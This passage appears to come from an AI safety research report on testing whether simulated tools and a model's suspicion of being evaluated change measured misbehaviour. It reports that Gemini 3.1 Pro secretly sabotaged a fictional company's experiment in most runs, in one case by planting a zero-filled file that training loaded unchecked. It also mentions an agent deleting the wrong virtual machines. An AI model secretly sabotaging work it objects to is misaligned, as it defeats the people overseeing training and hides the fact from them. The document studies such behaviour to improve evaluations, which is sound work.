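Another set of audits shows how hard it is to tell whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to place models in a fictional AI company whose experiment they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs (58%) where it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and in four of the other eight (50%). With so few runs, this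 difference could easily be chance.

In the clearest case, Gemini noticed that the training program would load any file left in a certain folder without checking it, and put a file of zeros there. The experiment then appeared to run normally but did nothing. In a simulated company, a weakness like this exists only because the scenario's author or the auditor supplied it. The simulation shows what Gemini may do when it finds such a weakness, but not how many real training programs have one.

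Lynch and colleagues present their rates as rough estimates and stress that simulated deployments are never perfect copies of real ones. A 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of secret sabotage spans 34% to 74%. That range reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of runs, so more runs would narrow it even if the simulated company were completely unlike a real one.

### Measuring the effect directly

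The paired runs proposed in the previous section would also help here if researchers used them to compare how often the candidate misbehaves with real and simulated tools.

Researchers need many runs to detect whether a simulator changes the rate of a rare misbehaviour. If the simulator doubles the rate from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 runs, they would need about 235,000 runs with real tools and as many with simulated ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it doubles the rate from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 of each would be enough. Researchers should therefore start with common, less serious faults, and with tasks in which tools often fail.

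Evaluators could learn more from each run by introducing errors on purpose. Starting from a container with real tools, they could hide a known share of failures, add false ones, or replace some error messages with confirmations. The results would show how much each kind of error changes the rate of misbehaviour, and therefore which kinds a simulator most needs to avoid. A model that behaves the same whether or not its tools fail would be much safer to evaluate in simulation than one that doesn't.

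When misbehaviour is too rare to measure this way, researchers can examine individual simulated runs that contain serious misbehaviour. In each run, they can find the last doubtful tool response before the misbehaviour and replace it with the correct one. They can then have the candidate continue a hundred times from the corrected response and a hundred times from the original. If the candidate misbehaves in 30 of the uncorrected runs and two of the corrected ones, the simulator's mistake was probably an important cause.

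That procedure finds only misbehaviour that the simulator helped to cause. To find misbehaviour that the simulator hid, researchers need real incidents, such as Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines. They could simulate each incident many times from the user's original request, without giving the simulator the recording of what went wrong. In Sol's case, they would count how often the machine that was missing in the real incident was also missing in the simulation, and how often Sol chose another. A simulator that usually invented the missing machine would forecast this kind of accident poorly, however high its realism win rate.

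OpenAI could also still test its forecast for GPT-5.5. It has the older model's conversations and the newer model's real runs, so it could repeat the simulation with its current pipeline and score the simulated and real runs with the same monitor. This would show whether the simulator works for a model that acts differently from its predecessor. It would no longer be a true prediction, though, because the outcome is already known, and people would have to avoid tuning the simulator to match it. Also running GPT-5.5 on its own coding prefixes would separate the simulator's errors from changes in what employees asked for, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT.
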